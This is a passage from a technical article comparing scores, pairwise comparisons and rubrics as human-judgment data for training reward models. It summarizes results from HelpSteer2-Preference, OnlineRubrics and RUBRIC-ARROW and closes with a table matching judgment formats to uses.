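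Shah and colleagues model a score as an item's true value plus random noise, and a comparison as the sign of the true difference plus noise. For both formats, the average squared error is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of judgments. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a fuller version of this work, concludes that the better format depends only on the noise in each format and the range of true values.

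The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold. When the largest possible difference between items equals the noise in a comparison, its upper bound on the error is more than two million times its lower bound. But we can calculate the answer directly for two responses. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The developer can afford either 100 comparisons or 100 scores of each response, which take about the same amount of reading. If the developer knows the noise levels, the standard errors of the estimated gap are:

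| True gap | Noise in a comparison | Standard error from scores | Standard error from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Almost 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

A judge who compares two responses by privately scoring each one would have comparison noise of 1.41. The comparisons then lose information, so the developer needs 57% more of them to match the scores. For close responses, comparisons become the better choice when their noise is below about 1.13. Comparisons measure large gaps poorly, but with a gap of 2 and noise of 1, the better response wins 98% of the time, which leaves little doubt about the order.

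Experiments with small groups show a similar difference between learning an order and learning values. Shah and colleagues repeatedly sampled five workers per format and estimated the true values for three tasks. Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did in all three. For distances between cities, Kendall's tau was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with scores. For the number of spelling mistakes, it was 0.28 with comparisons and 0.13 with scores, but the squared errors in the values were almost the same, at 0.358 and 0.350 respectively.

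Those tasks mostly had factual answers, and the workers weren't experts, so the error rates may not apply to judgments of essays or advice. Shah and colleagues recommend estimating the noise with a small pilot in both formats, using questions with known answers. For matters of taste, a developer can repeat questions instead.

### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with language models in *HELPSTEER2-PREFERENCE*. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but couldn't declare a tie.

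Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences, then removed the 10% of pairs with too wide a spread and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

With the zeros included, preferences correlated with differences in helpfulness scores at 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons separated many responses that the scores did not.

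The scores and comparisons agree partly because the same people gave both, with both responses in view. Hsee's experiments suggest that the scores could differ more from the comparisons if people saw each response alone. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that scorers trained on comparisons derived from scores did relatively poorly.

They then trained scorers from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench:

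| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary log loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, log loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, log loss weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores, then comparisons with ordinary log loss | 92.7 |
| Scores, then comparisons with a margin | 93.0 |
| Scores, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

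The margin version subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the gap between the two responses' scores before computing the loss, so a "much better" response has to score further ahead. The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 instead, which has the same effect as repeating the stronger preferences in the training data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much if training uses all the information in the labels. Their best scorer trained only on scores and their best trained only on comparisons were about equally accurate, at 93.0 and 92.7. Two such scorers can still order responses differently. If one is wrong on 7.0% of pairs and the other on 7.3%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 14.3% of pairs.

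Weighting comparisons by strength of preference can also change the ordering the model is taught. The teasing reply from the earlier example wins 60% of comparisons narrowly and loses 40% badly. If narrow preferences get a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, its wins count for 0.6 and its losses for 1.2, so the plain reply ranks first.

Training on scores and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7. Each result has a sampling error of about half a point, so this is only modest evidence that the combination helps. Pushing the model's weights beyond where the comparison training left them raised the result to 94.1, but this step added no new judgments.

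The combined scorer also lost the original scale. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, while the rating-trained scorer's usually stay between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the rating-trained scorer for filtering data, where a cutoff can have a fixed meaning, and the comparison-trained scorer for reinforcement learning.

### Training on both at once

HelpSteer2's second stage uses only comparisons, so nothing keeps the scorer close to the ratings. A developer can instead use a joint loss:

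squared error on scores + λ × log loss on comparisons,

where λ is the weight given to the comparisons. If both formats reflect the same utility, scores can put different prompts on a common scale while comparisons separate responses with tied scores. The developer also has to fit the link, because a one-point gap in ratings need not correspond to winning 73% of comparisons.

If the formats disagree, λ, the weight on the comparison loss, can decide the ordering. In the grieving-user example, the kind reply had a mean score of 5.8 and the blunt one 5.2, but the blunt reply won 65% of comparisons. With one squared error for each reply and the ordinary logistic link, the scorer ranks the kind reply first when λ is below 4 and the blunt reply first when it is above 4. Choosing λ by accuracy on new comparisons therefore favors the comparisons' ordering, while choosing it by error on new ratings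 favors the ratings' ordering.

A scorer with a separate output for each format avoids this compromise. The outputs can learn from the same features of the text, and the developer can see which responses they order differently. The developer still has to choose which output to use for those responses.

### Turning comparisons into criteria

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that uses comparisons to extend a rubric while a language model is learning from it. For each prompt, a second model compares eight responses from the current model with eight from an earlier version, one pair at a time. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that training step.

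For example, a rubric might give 9 points for mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that mentions this and adds irrelevant chemistry gets the same full marks as one that adds nothing. Comparing the two answers can reveal the irrelevant material and lead to a new criterion that penalizes it.

The method assumes that the true utility is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some missing ones. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of training is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the language model. If two missing criteria have weights of 5 and 3, adding the first with its correct weight reduces the total missing weight from 8 to 3. The proof doesn't cover adding a criterion with the wrong weight, or preferences that no weighted sum can express.

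They tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The last row uses responses from the previous training step as the earlier version:

| Reward during training | Score on human-written rubrics | Win rate on the same prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score from a model judge | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
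| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses beat criteria drawn from single responses by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval, a public test in which a model judge compares responses. Adjusting for length reduces the lead to 1.0 points, and on the human-written rubrics it is only 0.3 points. As in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, training with comparisons looks better when the test also uses comparisons.

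The two sources of criteria also differ in that the single-response method used only responses from the original model, while the pairs included responses from the current one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from noticing new faults as they appear rather than from comparing responses. Giving the single-response method the current model's responses would separate the two effects.

No person chooses a winner in this process. The second model determines which differences count and how much, so its criteria reflect the intended judge's utility only if it weights differences as the judge would.

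### Training a rubric judge on preferences

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses people's preferences to train one model that writes rubrics and another, the judge, that applies them. The judge scores each response separately. For each criterion, it subtracts the probability of "false" from the probability of "true", then takes a weighted average of the results.

Training alternates between the two models. The judge earns a reward when a score it gives the preferred response is above the other response's average score, or when a score it gives the other response is below the preferred response's average. The rubric writer earns a reward when the judge, using its rubric, puts the preferred response first. It loses some of that reward if the rubric is long or repetitive.

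Jiang and colleagues prove that if the noise in the judge's scores is independent and symmetric, the judge's average reward exceeds one half exactly when its mean score is higher for the preferred response. Comparing a score with an average of several scores, instead of with a single score, also makes the reward more reliable. When the gap in mean scores equals the standard deviation of the noise, comparing two single scores gives the right order 76% of the time, and comparing one score with an average of eight raises this to 83%.

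The reinforcement learning stage needs only preferences, but before it the models learn from existing rubrics and from GPT-5-mini's marks on individual criteria. This preparation accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy on the paper's benchmarks. An untrained Qwen-3-8B, prompted to write and apply rubrics, averaged 57.3%. The preparation raised this to 69.3%, and training on preferences then raised it to 73.1%.

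The evidence on tie-breaking is mixed. On InfoBench, the judge's probabilities resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, they resolved 68 of 115, and random numbers resolved 67.

A rubric can pick the preferred response using the wrong criteria. If longer answers usually win, a criterion that favors detail can earn as much reward as one that describes what people liked. *PaTaRM* and *IRPM* (2026) train scorers of single responses by sampling several scores for each response in a preference pair and rewarding the scores that put the preferred response ahead. This teaches the scorer an ordering, but its written explanations need a separate check, such as asking people to mark the same criteria.

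These methods can also hide disagreement between formats. Jiang and colleagues prepare their models only on pairs in which GPT-5-mini's marks on individual criteria favor the preferred response. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for judging generated images, writes a rubric to explain each preference, then revises or discards any rubric that doesn't produce the same winner when applied. Its rubrics raised three model judges' agreement with human preferences by 1.7 to 6.3 points. But both filters remove cases in which a rubric and a comparison disagree, so the remaining data can't show whether the two formats share a utility.

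### Matching the format to the use

Before combining formats, a developer should keep the judgments from an agreement test out of training, including all the disagreements. Those judgments make most of the checks in this table possible:

| Use | Likely failure | Format to start with | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses | Ties or reversals among close candidates | Comparisons of responses to the same prompt | On new prompts with n responses each, measure how good the scorer's picks are |
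| Reward for reinforcement learning | Gaps that don't reflect importance, and new kinds of response | Comparisons with degrees of preference, collected again as the model changes | Judge the newest responses in a second format, including some with rare but serious faults |
| Filtering data with a fixed cutoff | Scores that mean different things for different prompts | Single scores with a description of each point | Have people judge responses near the cutoff from many prompts |
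| Enforcing requirements or finding faults | Missing, overlapping or misjudged criteria | Rubric | Compare the totals with people's overall choices |
| Serving people who disagree | A majority's mild preference outweighs a minority's strong one, or the reverse | Scores and comparisons from the same people | See whether the mean and the Borda count give the same order |
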